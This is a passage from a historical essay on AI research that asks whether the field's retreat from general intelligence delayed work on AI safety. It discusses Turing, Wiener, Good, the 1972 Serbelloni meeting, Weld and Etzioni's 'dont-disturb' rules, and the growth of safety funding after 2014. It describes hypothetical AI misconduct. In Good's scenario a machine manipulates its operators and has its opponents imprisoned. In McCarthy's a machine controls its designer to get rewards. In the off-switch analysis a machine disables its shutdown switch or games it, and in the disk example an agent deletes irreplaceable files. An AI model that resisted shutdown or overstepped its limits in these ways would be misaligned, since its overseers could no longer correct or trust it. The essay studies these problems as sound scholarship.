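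Hardware had also become better suited to neural networks. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, which provided cheap parallel computing power. Strategic Computing's parallel machines had suited weather models better than symbolic AI. Training a neural network is more like running a weather model, because it is mostly arithmetic that many processors can do at once.

Narrow funding thus paid for much of the method, but the general goal also mattered. Hinton and other researchers had broader interests than the companies that wanted cheque readers. Companies that said they aimed to build AGI later paid to train much larger models. Haigh cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have spent that much without expecting wide use. The history therefore supports the National Research Council's advice to fund competing approaches rather than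 narrow work alone.

### Companies with a general goal

Shane Legg, one of the three people who chose the term AGI, later co-founded DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind built a system that learned to play a range of Atari video games and another that played Go at the highest level. A game produces its own score, so a program can practise without a person marking its answers. A collection of different games also tests a program's breadth. DeepMind then worked on predicting protein shapes, for which its researchers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

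OpenAI and later Anthropic also set out to build increasingly general systems. Haigh describes their talk of AGI as a revival of the early dream of humanlike intelligence, which AI researchers had gradually distanced themselves from.

Opinions about whether they had succeeded changed quickly. In 2021, *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, from Stanford's long-running AI100 study, still classified all of the most advanced AI applications as narrow. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that by 2026 three researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and one at the University of Virginia had argued in *Nature* that some existing systems were generally intelligent by reasonable standards. A single model can now write software, translate, interpret pictures, solve hard mathematical problems and carry out long tasks with little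 help. Whether or not one calls these abilities AGI, they are much closer to the Dartmouth goal than anything AI had produced by 2000.

Voss and Jovanović thought in 2023 that language models were extremely unlikely to become AGI with minor improvements, because they could not reason reliably or keep learning after training. Haigh doubted in his column that a technology good at "faking intelligence" could be the basis for real intelligence. When he changed a few words in a well-known probability puzzle, ChatGPT kept giving the answer to the original. Both criticisms concern older models, and reasoning has since improved greatly. The objection that models cannot keep learning after training is more specific, and better answers to puzzles would not refute it.

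The main American AI society, which had changed its name to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), brought out a report in March 2025 on where AI research was heading. According to Senator, 25 experienced researchers prepared it with help from 15 other contributors and a survey with 475 respondents. Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, notes that it covers 17 topics, including reasoning, agents, robots, ethics and scientific discovery. The report therefore treats AI as a collection of research problems rather than as one race to build AGI. Rodney Brooks, who had complained in 1991 about the retreat into subproblems, helped write the report and joined a panel on the difference between how people perceive AI and what it can do.

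### How the money changed

Haigh describes AI as mostly academic and government-funded in the 20th century and mostly commercial and investor-funded in the 21st. This is true of the most prominent research, but private money was already important in the 1980s. Senator estimates that commercial investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985. Federal spending on AI research that year was $157 million. But most of the private money paid for products, so universities still depended on the government.

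Companies now pay for AI products and much of the research behind them. Senator, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, over 80 times the 1985 estimate after adjusting for inflation. Neither figure is a research budget, and the two may not cover the same kinds of spending, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

AI in the 1980s depended on a few laboratories, on expensive computers and on promises of spectacular success, three weaknesses that Haigh identified in Communications of the ACM. All three still exist in some form.

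The leading laboratories are still few, but they have more sources of money. In 1987 a change of mind at DARPA could affect most of the basic AI research in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not all depend on one official, and a company that loses one investor can look for another. But investors can lose confidence at the same time, as they did with expert systems. The research has also become more uniform, so much of the field would be affected at once if progress with large language models stalled. Senator counted one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at the AAAI conference of 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

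Hardware is a greater obstacle for universities than it was in the 1980s. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, which exceeds everything DARPA spent on basic AI research in 1988, even after adjusting for inflation. Senator notes that researchers have moved from universities to companies partly because large models need so much infrastructure. But hardware makers are in a stronger position than the makers of Lisp machines were. Some of the richest companies in the world make today's AI processors, and they can spread development costs over a huge number of customers.

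The industry still makes bold promises. In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI within four or five years, and Elon Musk within one or two. Haigh compares them to Simon, who made a similar forecast in 1960 for the following decade. Haigh thinks investors are relying more on faith in AGI than on proven savings. Senator cites a finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing, although 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one purpose.

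This widespread use is the main difference from the period Haigh describes, when the field had few products to sell and needed sponsors who believed in its future. Expert systems found customers in the 1980s, but their success did little to support general research. As Senator explains, customers wanted systems already filled with knowledge of their business, so each sale paid mainly for specialised work. A large language model already has knowledge of many subjects, and its maker can sell the same model to a law firm, a hospital and a software company. Revenue from narrow uses can therefore pay for a better general model, though it may not cover the full cost if investors withdraw.

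## Early warnings about intelligent machines and the field's response, 1950 to 1990

The retreat from general intelligence could have delayed safety research only if researchers would otherwise have done some. How much they did while general intelligence was still their goal is evidence of whether they would have. By 1965, three mathematicians had published warnings about intelligent machines in places where AI researchers could easily find them. A few researchers discussed the warnings, but hardly any did research based on them.

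### Turing on loss of control

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The idea predates computers. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an online timeline of early arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, begins with an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would come to rule and wanted people to destroy them all.

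Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings, from 1951. Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled as a species. His argument is that if machines make better decisions than people do, people may hand over one decision after another until they can no longer manage without the machines, even if the machines are not hostile.

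### Wiener on the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener of MIT founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine no more intelligent than people could still be dangerous if it worked faster than they could follow and pursued a badly chosen goal.

Speed matters because people can stop a machine only if they find out in time that something is wrong. Wiener thought learning made this harder. Arthur Samuel's draughts program chose moves by weighting features of the board, such as the number of pieces each side had, and adjusted the weights after studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, a program of this kind could beat its programmer, who no longer fully understood why it preferred one move to another.

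Wiener's example of a badly chosen goal was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would be much worse. It would have to practise on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game gave points for destroying enemy bases but took none away for losing cities, the machine could win by sacrificing every city it was meant to protect. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation".

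Samuel replied in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This is a reasonable response to the fear that machines will develop desires of their own, but it does not address Wiener's main point, which is that a machine can do harm by doing exactly what its programmer specified, as the bottle factory does when it ruins its owner.

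Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on Wiener's work, he called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought events had shown it to be largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). He also expected computers to take over many more human tasks, and admitted that recent progress in chips would have worried Wiener even more.

### Good on runaway improvement

Like Turing and Donald Michie, the statistician I. J. Good had worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good considered a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the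 last invention people ever had to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to the passage in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how quickly machines become harder to improve. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. If each later design is equally difficult, the second machine needs six months, the third needs three, and the whole series takes less than two years. But if each design is four times as difficult as the one before, the second machine needs two years and the third needs four, so progress slows. Nobody in 1965 could measure which case was more realistic.

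Good was nevertheless willing to give dates, which Muehlhauser collected:

| Written | Good's prediction |
|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in about 13 to 30 years, or between 1972 and 1989 |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science in 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years |

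In his 1959 estimate, Good assumed that someone would build such a brain within a century, which he thought likely. Good (1962) reasoned that most of the work of evolution had gone into producing simple animals. He argued that once engineers could build a machine equal to a small lizard, they could build one equal to a human baby at many times the expense, and one equal to an infant Newton for a little more. They could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one. He put the cost at between $50 million and $5 billion.

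These dates passed without such a machine. Good had also thought about safeguards. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend who should operate it and suggest older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or imprisoned. Good wanted researchers to start an association to study the subject and hoped they would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

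Loss of control, a misstated purpose and runaway improvement can occur separately. Wiener's bottle factory has the wrong purpose, but its owner can still close it once he sees the accounts. A government that relies on a machine for every decision may lose control even if the machine does what the government asked. Runaway improvement makes both problems more urgent because it leaves people less time to notice a mistake. Better ways of stating goals would have helped the factory owner in 1960, long before anyone could build Good's machine.

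### The Serbelloni meeting

The warnings reached the mainstream press. In 1964, *Fortune* opened a feature on computers with humanity's old fear that its own devices might destroy it (Burck, *Will the computer outwit man?*). That year, Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon contributed to a book on computers and the future of society. But AI researchers made their most serious attempt to discuss the dangers in June 1972, when ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives.

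Michie organised the meeting, and the Rockefeller Foundation, which had helped pay for the Dartmouth workshop, hosted it. John McCarthy attended, as did researchers from IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. The only participant from outside computing was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. The villa's director thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

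Michie gave the participants Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines and an essay by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT critic of AI. They also had a paper by Richard Gregory, Michie's former colleague at Edinburgh, who warned that a technology's important effects often come from causes nobody notices. For instance, horse-drawn buses had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and people there became ill.

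The group listed dangers that people still discuss. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control of systems too complex to understand. Computer networks that ran cities might operate without regard for human values. Governments might use AI to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens, and countries might compete ruthlessly to develop it. In an article the next year, Michie described possible countermeasures, including audits of computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people to use intelligent systems.

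But the group did not commit to any of this. Its members jointly concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy thought it was too early to speculate, and expected AI itself to help people understand the consequences of different policies.

McCarthy had already noticed a specific danger in machines that improve themselves in ways people do not understand. If a machine's goal is to make its designer press a reward button, controlling the designer may be easier than pleasing him. This combines a misstated purpose, since the designer wanted good work, with a loss of control. McCarthy thought existing research of this kind was too primitive to be dangerous.

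Powell argues that "too early" was partly an excuse, and that threats to funding helped motivate it. In April 1971, Michie planned to discuss only threats, such as unemployment and military dangers. By the time of the meeting, James Lighthill was reviewing British AI, and the agenda also covered benefits. The timing fits Powell's explanation, but Michie could not have read the final version of Lighthill's survey, which Lighthill finished a month after the meeting.

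Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that the other participants had shown little interest. He could not find enough money or people to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 or 1976. He also raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh. He turned increasingly to historians and politicians because AI researchers were not interested.

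Their lack of interest is surprising given the answers to another question in Michie's 1972 poll, about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk was "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Michie did not ask when a takeover might happen, and he does not report how many people answered. Still, the answers suggest that many researchers thought the danger was more than negligible, though few did anything about it.

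### Weizenbaum and the military protests

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* appeared in 1976. He accused AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", of failing to question what their work would do to humanity. *GOOD DATA GOING BAD*, a 1984 magazine column, summarises his case. He thought people were developing technology for its own sake and letting the market determine which inventions survived. He also thought that computer systems were already becoming too complicated to understand, and that human values played no part in how AI programs reached their decisions.

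This criticism applied to computers already in use, so it did not depend on forecasts of general intelligence. It also went further than Wiener's. Stating the goal better might save his bottle factory, but Weizenbaum wanted "human answers" to human questions and thought some problems did not call for a technical solution at all.

McCarthy and others defended their field in critical reviews. Michie accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy" and later debated him on television. But Powell points out that the two men shared several concerns, including one about programs that nobody could understand. Their disagreement over whether AI was worth pursuing may have hidden how much they agreed about its dangers.

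Military uses of computers led to more organised protest. In the early 1980s American computer scientists, including Terry Winograd, founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. It opposed reliance on computers in nuclear war and criticised DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a Defense Department panel on the "Star Wars" missile defence. He argued that nobody could trust its software, because it would have to work the first time, in an attack that nobody could realistically rehearse. Parnas was worried about ordinary programming errors, but like Wiener, he feared that a machine would act in a war before people could correct it.

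### Waldrop and the "Frankenstein issue"

At the 1984 panel on the "Dark Ages" of AI, Mitchell Waldrop of Science magazine urged researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He had just attended a seminar where people from many backgrounds discussed the effects of AI. McDermott and colleagues record that Waldrop found the public's fears as exaggerated as its hopes, but not groundless. People were afraid of losing their jobs, of governments and companies invading their privacy, and of becoming cogs in a vast machine.

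These fears concerned present or near-future computers, and by "Frankenstein" Waldrop mainly meant being replaced at work. He did not mention machines that might seize control, but he asked AI researchers to take a collective position on the harm their work might do, as people expected physicists to do about arms control and chemists about toxic waste.

Roger Schank, who spoke next, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and said it did not matter what the general public believed. He worried instead about the opinion of large companies, which could influence the Defense Department. He was talking about whether inflated expectations would damage the field, so his remark was not a considered reply on safety.

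### How much safety work there was

Between 1956 and 1990, AI researchers wrote essays and arguments about the dangers of intelligent machines, held one small conference on them, and made some proposals that nobody carried out. There is no sign of a lasting research programme on how to control a future general machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* has seven dated entries for these years. Three cover work by I. J. Good, and two others are wholly or partly about novels. Only one covers work by someone who worked mainly in AI, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec accepted that intelligent machines would threaten people's existence, but thought civilisation could not survive other dangers, such as asteroids and new viruses, without them.

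The timeline probably understates how much people discussed the subject. It lists only new ideas, so it would leave out a seminar on old ones, and it omits both Wiener's article and the Serbelloni meeting. But a funded research programme would probably have produced some new ideas, and the timeline has hardly any from AI laboratories.

### Why so little followed

One explanation is that researchers did not believe the field's boldest forecasts. Most of those in Michie's poll did not, and people who expect a danger in the distant future can reasonably leave it to others. But a majority expected human-level machines within 50 years, soon enough to justify some early work. Good, who believed his own forecasts, wanted the safeguards discussed by 1980, four years before the earliest date in his 1970 prediction.

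Even a researcher who expected general machines soon might not have worried about them. McCarthy thought AI would help people choose good policies. Good began his 1965 paper by stating that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1982 he suggested that it might be possible to build one and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics. This plan works only if the machine is already willing to give honest and useful advice, which is the condition Good had attached to his prediction.

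The arguments were also undeveloped. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 as extremely speculative, with no formal framework or observations to support it. A student looking for a thesis topic would have found little to build on. But arguments also stay undeveloped when nobody works on them, so their lack of development was partly a result of the neglect rather than a cause of it.

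The lack of a system to study probably explains more. No program of the 1960s could design a better version of itself or understand that someone might switch it off, so researchers could not test Good's predictions or Turing's. They could, however, have studied what happens when a program's goal is stated wrongly. Wiener noticed that draughts programs played well for most of a game but finished it clumsily, because they kept scoring positions with a formula that suited a fuller board. The formula was an imperfect substitute for winning. In draughts this was easy to detect, because the rules define a win, and a programmer could correct the formula and play again.

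## Whether the retreat from general intelligence delayed safety research

The argument that the retreat delayed safety research has four links:

1. General AI came to look remote.
2. Discussing it cost researchers credibility and grants.
3. Few funded researchers therefore studied its dangers.
4. Concern about those dangers grew outside the field, where AI researchers found it easier to dismiss.

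All four statements could be true and the argument could still fail, because something else may have kept researchers away from the subject.

### How remote general AI looked

Muehlhauser found very few predictions of human-level AI from the 1970s and 1980s, and researchers were still subdued two decades later. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing given earlier hopes.

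But researchers who were asked for dates gave ones not much later than those given before the retreat. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports three surveys. At a 2009 AGI conference, 21 people gave a median date of 2045 for superhuman machines. In a larger survey of people at AI conferences and highly cited AI researchers, the median for every group fell between 2040 and 2050. In the third survey, 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 gave a median of 2061 for machines that do every task better than human workers.

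These are waits of roughly 30 to 45 years. In Michie's 1972 poll, the middle respondent also expected to wait between 20 and 50 years. The surveys used different questions and different groups of people, and the group at an AGI conference was probably more optimistic than most. None covers the 1980s or 1990s, when pessimism may have been deepest. Still, the retreat may have changed what researchers worked on and talked about more than when they expected general AI to arrive.

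### The cost of discussing it

Several researchers have described the stigma from experience. Shane Legg of DeepMind recalled that people once considered talk of AGI "the lunatic fringe", according to Google DeepMind's podcast. He was describing attitudes to building general AI. People who warned about its dangers had a further problem, because their warnings made sense only to those who already took the possibility of general AI seriously.

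Warnings about AI could also annoy colleagues who worried about funding. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reports that after a paper described how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors because they were concerned about how such publications might affect AI research funding. He also collected insults that critics had used about people who worry about AI, including "paranoid" and "pseudoscientific". As a safety researcher arguing against these critics, he had a reason to choose the harshest examples.

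This is reasonable evidence that the subject damaged people's credibility, but weak evidence about grants. The senior researchers feared for AI funding as a whole, which is different from an agency rejecting a proposal because it concerned safety. They also complained long after the retreat. Nobody has produced a set of rejected proposals from the 1980s or 1990s, and researchers who expected a rejection would not have written any. One well-known safety paper from those years had public funding, though.

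### Weld and Etzioni's First Law

In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington presented a paper at the main American AI conference on how to stop a program from doing harm while it follows orders. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots must put people's safety above obedience. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent's owner tells it to bring disk use below 90 per cent. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the agent does exactly what its owner asked, but it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

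Their remedy was a kind of rule called "dont-disturb". The user gives the program a condition C, and the program must not make C false anywhere it was true at the start. In symbols, W<sub>0</sub> is a description of the world before the program acts, W<sub>j</sub> is a description after its jth action, and θ picks out a particular case, such as one file. A plan obeys the rule if, for every j and every θ:

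if W<sub>0</sub> implies Cθ, then W<sub>j</sub> implies Cθ

To protect files, C could be "f is on backup tape or f still exists", which lets the program delete only files that are on tape.

The rule forbids new damage but does not require the program to repair old damage. If C is "this file is private" and one of the user's files was public at the start, the program may leave it public. Rules of this kind can never contradict one another, because a program can obey all of them by doing nothing. Rules that require the program to make conditions true, by contrast, can conflict.

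Before adding an action to its plan, the program compares each of the action's effects with each rule. If it finds a possible violation, it has four options:

- **Disavow.** The effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
- **Confront.** The effect happens only in certain circumstances, so the program makes sure that those circumstances don't arise.
- **Evade.** The program makes something else true so that the effect no longer breaks the rule.
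- **Refuse.** The program drops the action and looks for another way to reach its goal.

Suppose the disk agent considers deleting a file called paper.tex that is not on tape. It can't disavow the effect, because the file exists, and it can't confront it, because deletion always removes the file. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, or it can refuse and look for something else to delete. If it finds no safe way to free the space, it must disobey its user.

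Weld and Etzioni added a weaker rule, "restore", for mess that the program can clean up. For example, a program that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again when it finishes. Direct orders override "restore" but not "dont-disturb".

Each check takes little computation. The time it takes is proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the number of conditions in the rule, so checking an action with five effects against a rule with two conditions takes about ten comparisons. The main alternative was to give every possible state of the world a value and find the best plan, which might require the program to examine every plan. But the new rules could still lengthen the overall search, because the program might have to look much further for a safe plan.

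The method had severe limits, most of which Weld and Etzioni acknowledged. It assumed that the program had all the relevant information about the world, that nothing else changed the world, and that every action had predictable effects. Someone also had to think of each kind of harm in advance. Weld and Etzioni considered programs that would stop people from harming themselves, but expected users to find this "extremely annoying".

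The paper does not fit well with the claim that stigma kept researchers away. The two researchers who wrote it worked in a mainstream department, spoke at a mainstream conference and acknowledged grants from the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation. They did not state which grant covered which idea, so the agencies may have thought they were paying for research on planning. Even so, the two were able to use public money to study how a program might harm people, and they did not need a generally intelligent machine to do it.

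*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) seems to have drawn few responses. Pynadath and Tambe presented *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001) as one. Clarke had already discussed the laws' implications for information technology in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), published in a magazine for computer professionals. But no lasting programme grew out of this work, and Yampolskiy notes that Etzioni, whom he calls an early leader in AI safety, later became sceptical about the risks.

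The reference to Asimov may not have helped. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, from the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, although the robot was only avoiding sources of heat.

### Concern outside the field

The first lasting organisations devoted to the dangers of general AI began outside AI departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Burden and colleagues, the institute originally aimed to build advanced AI safely and only later concentrated on the risks. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large threats to humanity, including AI.

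These groups turned old worries into more precise problems. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful machine should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. Bostrom argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a machine would not become kinder just by becoming more intelligent. He and Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as more resources and protection from being switched off.

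Later work at MIRI on the off switch turned such an argument into a technical problem. Suppose a machine tries to maximise a score, and finishing its job is worth 10 points. If being switched off is worth nothing, the machine gains by disabling the switch, but if it is worth 15 points, the machine gains by alarming its owner into pressing the switch.

If doing the job safely and being switched off are both worth 10 points, the machine has an incentive to gamble. Suppose a risky plan has a one in ten chance of earning 100 points, and the machine can get itself switched off if the plan goes badly. The plan is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 points on average, nearly twice the value of doing the job safely.

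This reasoning treats the machine as one of Russell and Norvig's rational agents. Mainstream AI therefore supplied some of the tools for safety research even while most of its researchers worked on narrow tasks. Any of them could have studied the off-switch problem in 1995, because it can be worked out on paper without a computer.

Outsiders were easy to dismiss. Burden and colleagues describe how the astronomer Martin Rees, who took threats to humanity seriously enough to write a book about them, placed two well-known writers on runaway machine intelligence at or beyond "the visionary fringe". But Wiener was an insider at MIT, and Samuel still dismissed his warning in 1960.

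### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, president of the AAAI, the main American AI society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to consider the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Etzioni and Milind Tambe, who had co-written the 2001 response to Etzioni. None came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

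The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, stressed that the biologists had faced a sudden advance and had already paused some experiments, while AI had progressed steadily and its researchers saw no emergency.

One of the panel's three groups considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Its members were generally sceptical about this and about Good's intelligence explosion. They suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Horvitz and Selman's interim report does not explain how the panel judged that likelihood. It was reprinted in a book in 2012, still as an interim report.

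The panel still supported some safety research. It thought researchers should find better ways to understand and verify how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion. It also recommended research on systems that can explain their reasoning, on privacy and on criminals' possible use of AI. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces Stanford's long-running study of AI to this panel.

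The panel is the best evidence that AI researchers discounted the warnings partly because of who was making them. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. But the panel was also sceptical because AI was progressing slowly, so panellists would probably have doubted the same argument even from a colleague, though they might have asked for a fuller case before advising the public not to worry.

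### Other explanations for the neglect

Researchers had neglected safety before the retreat, even though the leading laboratories then had general goals and generous funding. The retreat therefore probably did not prevent research that was about to begin. But if the field had kept its general goals for another 20 years, it might have come to take the warnings more seriously and begun safety research.

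Another explanation is that researchers had no suitable systems to study. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safeguards for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) similarly says that early concerns were speculative because highly capable AI did not yet exist.

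Weld and Etzioni's paper and the off-switch problem show that some useful work was possible without such systems. Everitt and his co-authors also give a practical reason to start early, comparing it to how a city may make its buildings safe against earthquakes even if an earthquake is unlikely. Littman's argument better explains how much research people did than whether they could do any.

The subjects of recent papers support him. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counted 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Of these, 657 concern interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a trained model), 457 concern training models to behave as intended, and 286 concern red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Together these make up 60 per cent of the papers, and nearly all of this work needs a trained model.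 Only 27 papers concern the theory of intelligent agents, the kind of safety research that would have been easiest to do in 1990. Theorists often publish elsewhere, so the true imbalance is probably smaller.

Another objection is that safety research continued under other names. Weld and Etzioni asked how their work related to "software safety", on which Nancy Leveson had published a survey in 1986. Researchers in software verification try to prove that a program always meets a written specification. For a railway controller, the specification might forbid giving two trains permission to enter the same section of track at the same time. Such a proof covers every situation the specification describes, including those nobody has tested.

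Counting this work would make the field look much less negligent about the systems people were using. But verification checks a system against a specification that someone has already written, and Wiener worried that people would specify the wrong thing. A proof that the bottle factory always maximises output would not show that maximising output is safe for its owner. The older work therefore overlapped with research on controlling general machines but did not replace it. In later slides, Selman combined the two by proposing provable limits on what an AI system may do and separate programs to monitor it.

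### Whether slower progress bought time

The retreat could also have helped safety if it slowed the arrival of general AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the argument that progress is bad if it brings the deadline for solving the safety problem closer without helping to solve it. On this view, the 20 years the field spent on narrow tasks, such as configuring computers and transcribing speech, gave people more time to prepare.

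The retreat's effect on the time available to prepare for general AI depends on the difference between the two delays. If it postponed general AI by ten years and safety research by five, people gained five years of preparation, and if the delays were the other way around, they lost five. Nobody can measure either delay, but there is reason to think the delay to general AI was small. Selman points out that the core ideas of today's neural networks date from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data.

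Burden and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading systems doubled about every two years until 2012. That is 13 doublings from 1986 to 2012, or roughly an 8,000-fold increase. A better-funded general-intelligence project in 1990 would still have had to wait for most of this growth. It might have used existing computers better, or persuaded companies to build suitable ones sooner, but it could hardly have removed the need for more computing power.

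Extra time is also worth less if early research goes out of date. Yudkowsky has said he considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. Weld and Etzioni's rules depended on a program that explicitly states how its actions will affect things like files and tapes, and a neural network has no such statements to check. The problems they described have stayed relevant much longer than their solution. An earlier start might therefore have given later researchers clearer questions and more trained colleagues, but few methods they could use directly.

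### Safety research after 2014

Safety research grew after general aims had regained funding, which may help explain its growth. Selman reported that about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason he gave was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. He also mentioned that companies were investing on a scale new to the field.

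In April 2014 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published a newspaper article on the risks of AI with Stephen Hawking and other physicists. They argued that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, also dates to 2014, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. In January 2015 thousands of people signed the institute's open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, much of which went to university researchers as grants.

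AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, by Seb Farquhar, estimates that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all AI safety work in 2014. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had safety programmes. On the same estimates, universities' spending on technical safety research, excluding such institutes, rose from nothing in 2014 to about $1.2 million in 2016. Academics were evidently willing to do the work once someone paid for it, which suggests a lack of grants had been part of the problem.

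The subject also became easier for machine-learning researchers to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by a group from Google, OpenAI and two universities, described problems that researchers could study in existing systems. One was "negative side effects", or damage that a system does while pursuing its goal. Weld and Etzioni had raised this problem 22 years earlier with the agent that deletes a paper to free disk space. DeepMind published its own collection of test problems in 2017, and TIME reports that Legg later led the company's technical safety team for AGI.

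Governments became involved later. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and other countries followed. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports that the British institute tests leading models before release, but that political support for it has weakened. Some sceptics remained unconvinced. Andrew Ng, who had served on the AAAI panel, thought the future was too uncertain for concerns about advanced AI to be useful. Some people compared these concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that AI was more like a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

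### Money, staff and papers

Estimates of spending on AI safety have risen enormously, although they cover different things:

| Year | Spending on AI safety | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Two institutes that did almost all the work |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | All known organisations |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | All known organisations |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Work on reducing AI risk |
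| 2025 | About $570 million | Main philanthropic funders |
| 2026 | Up to $1.85 billion | The same kind of funders, expected |

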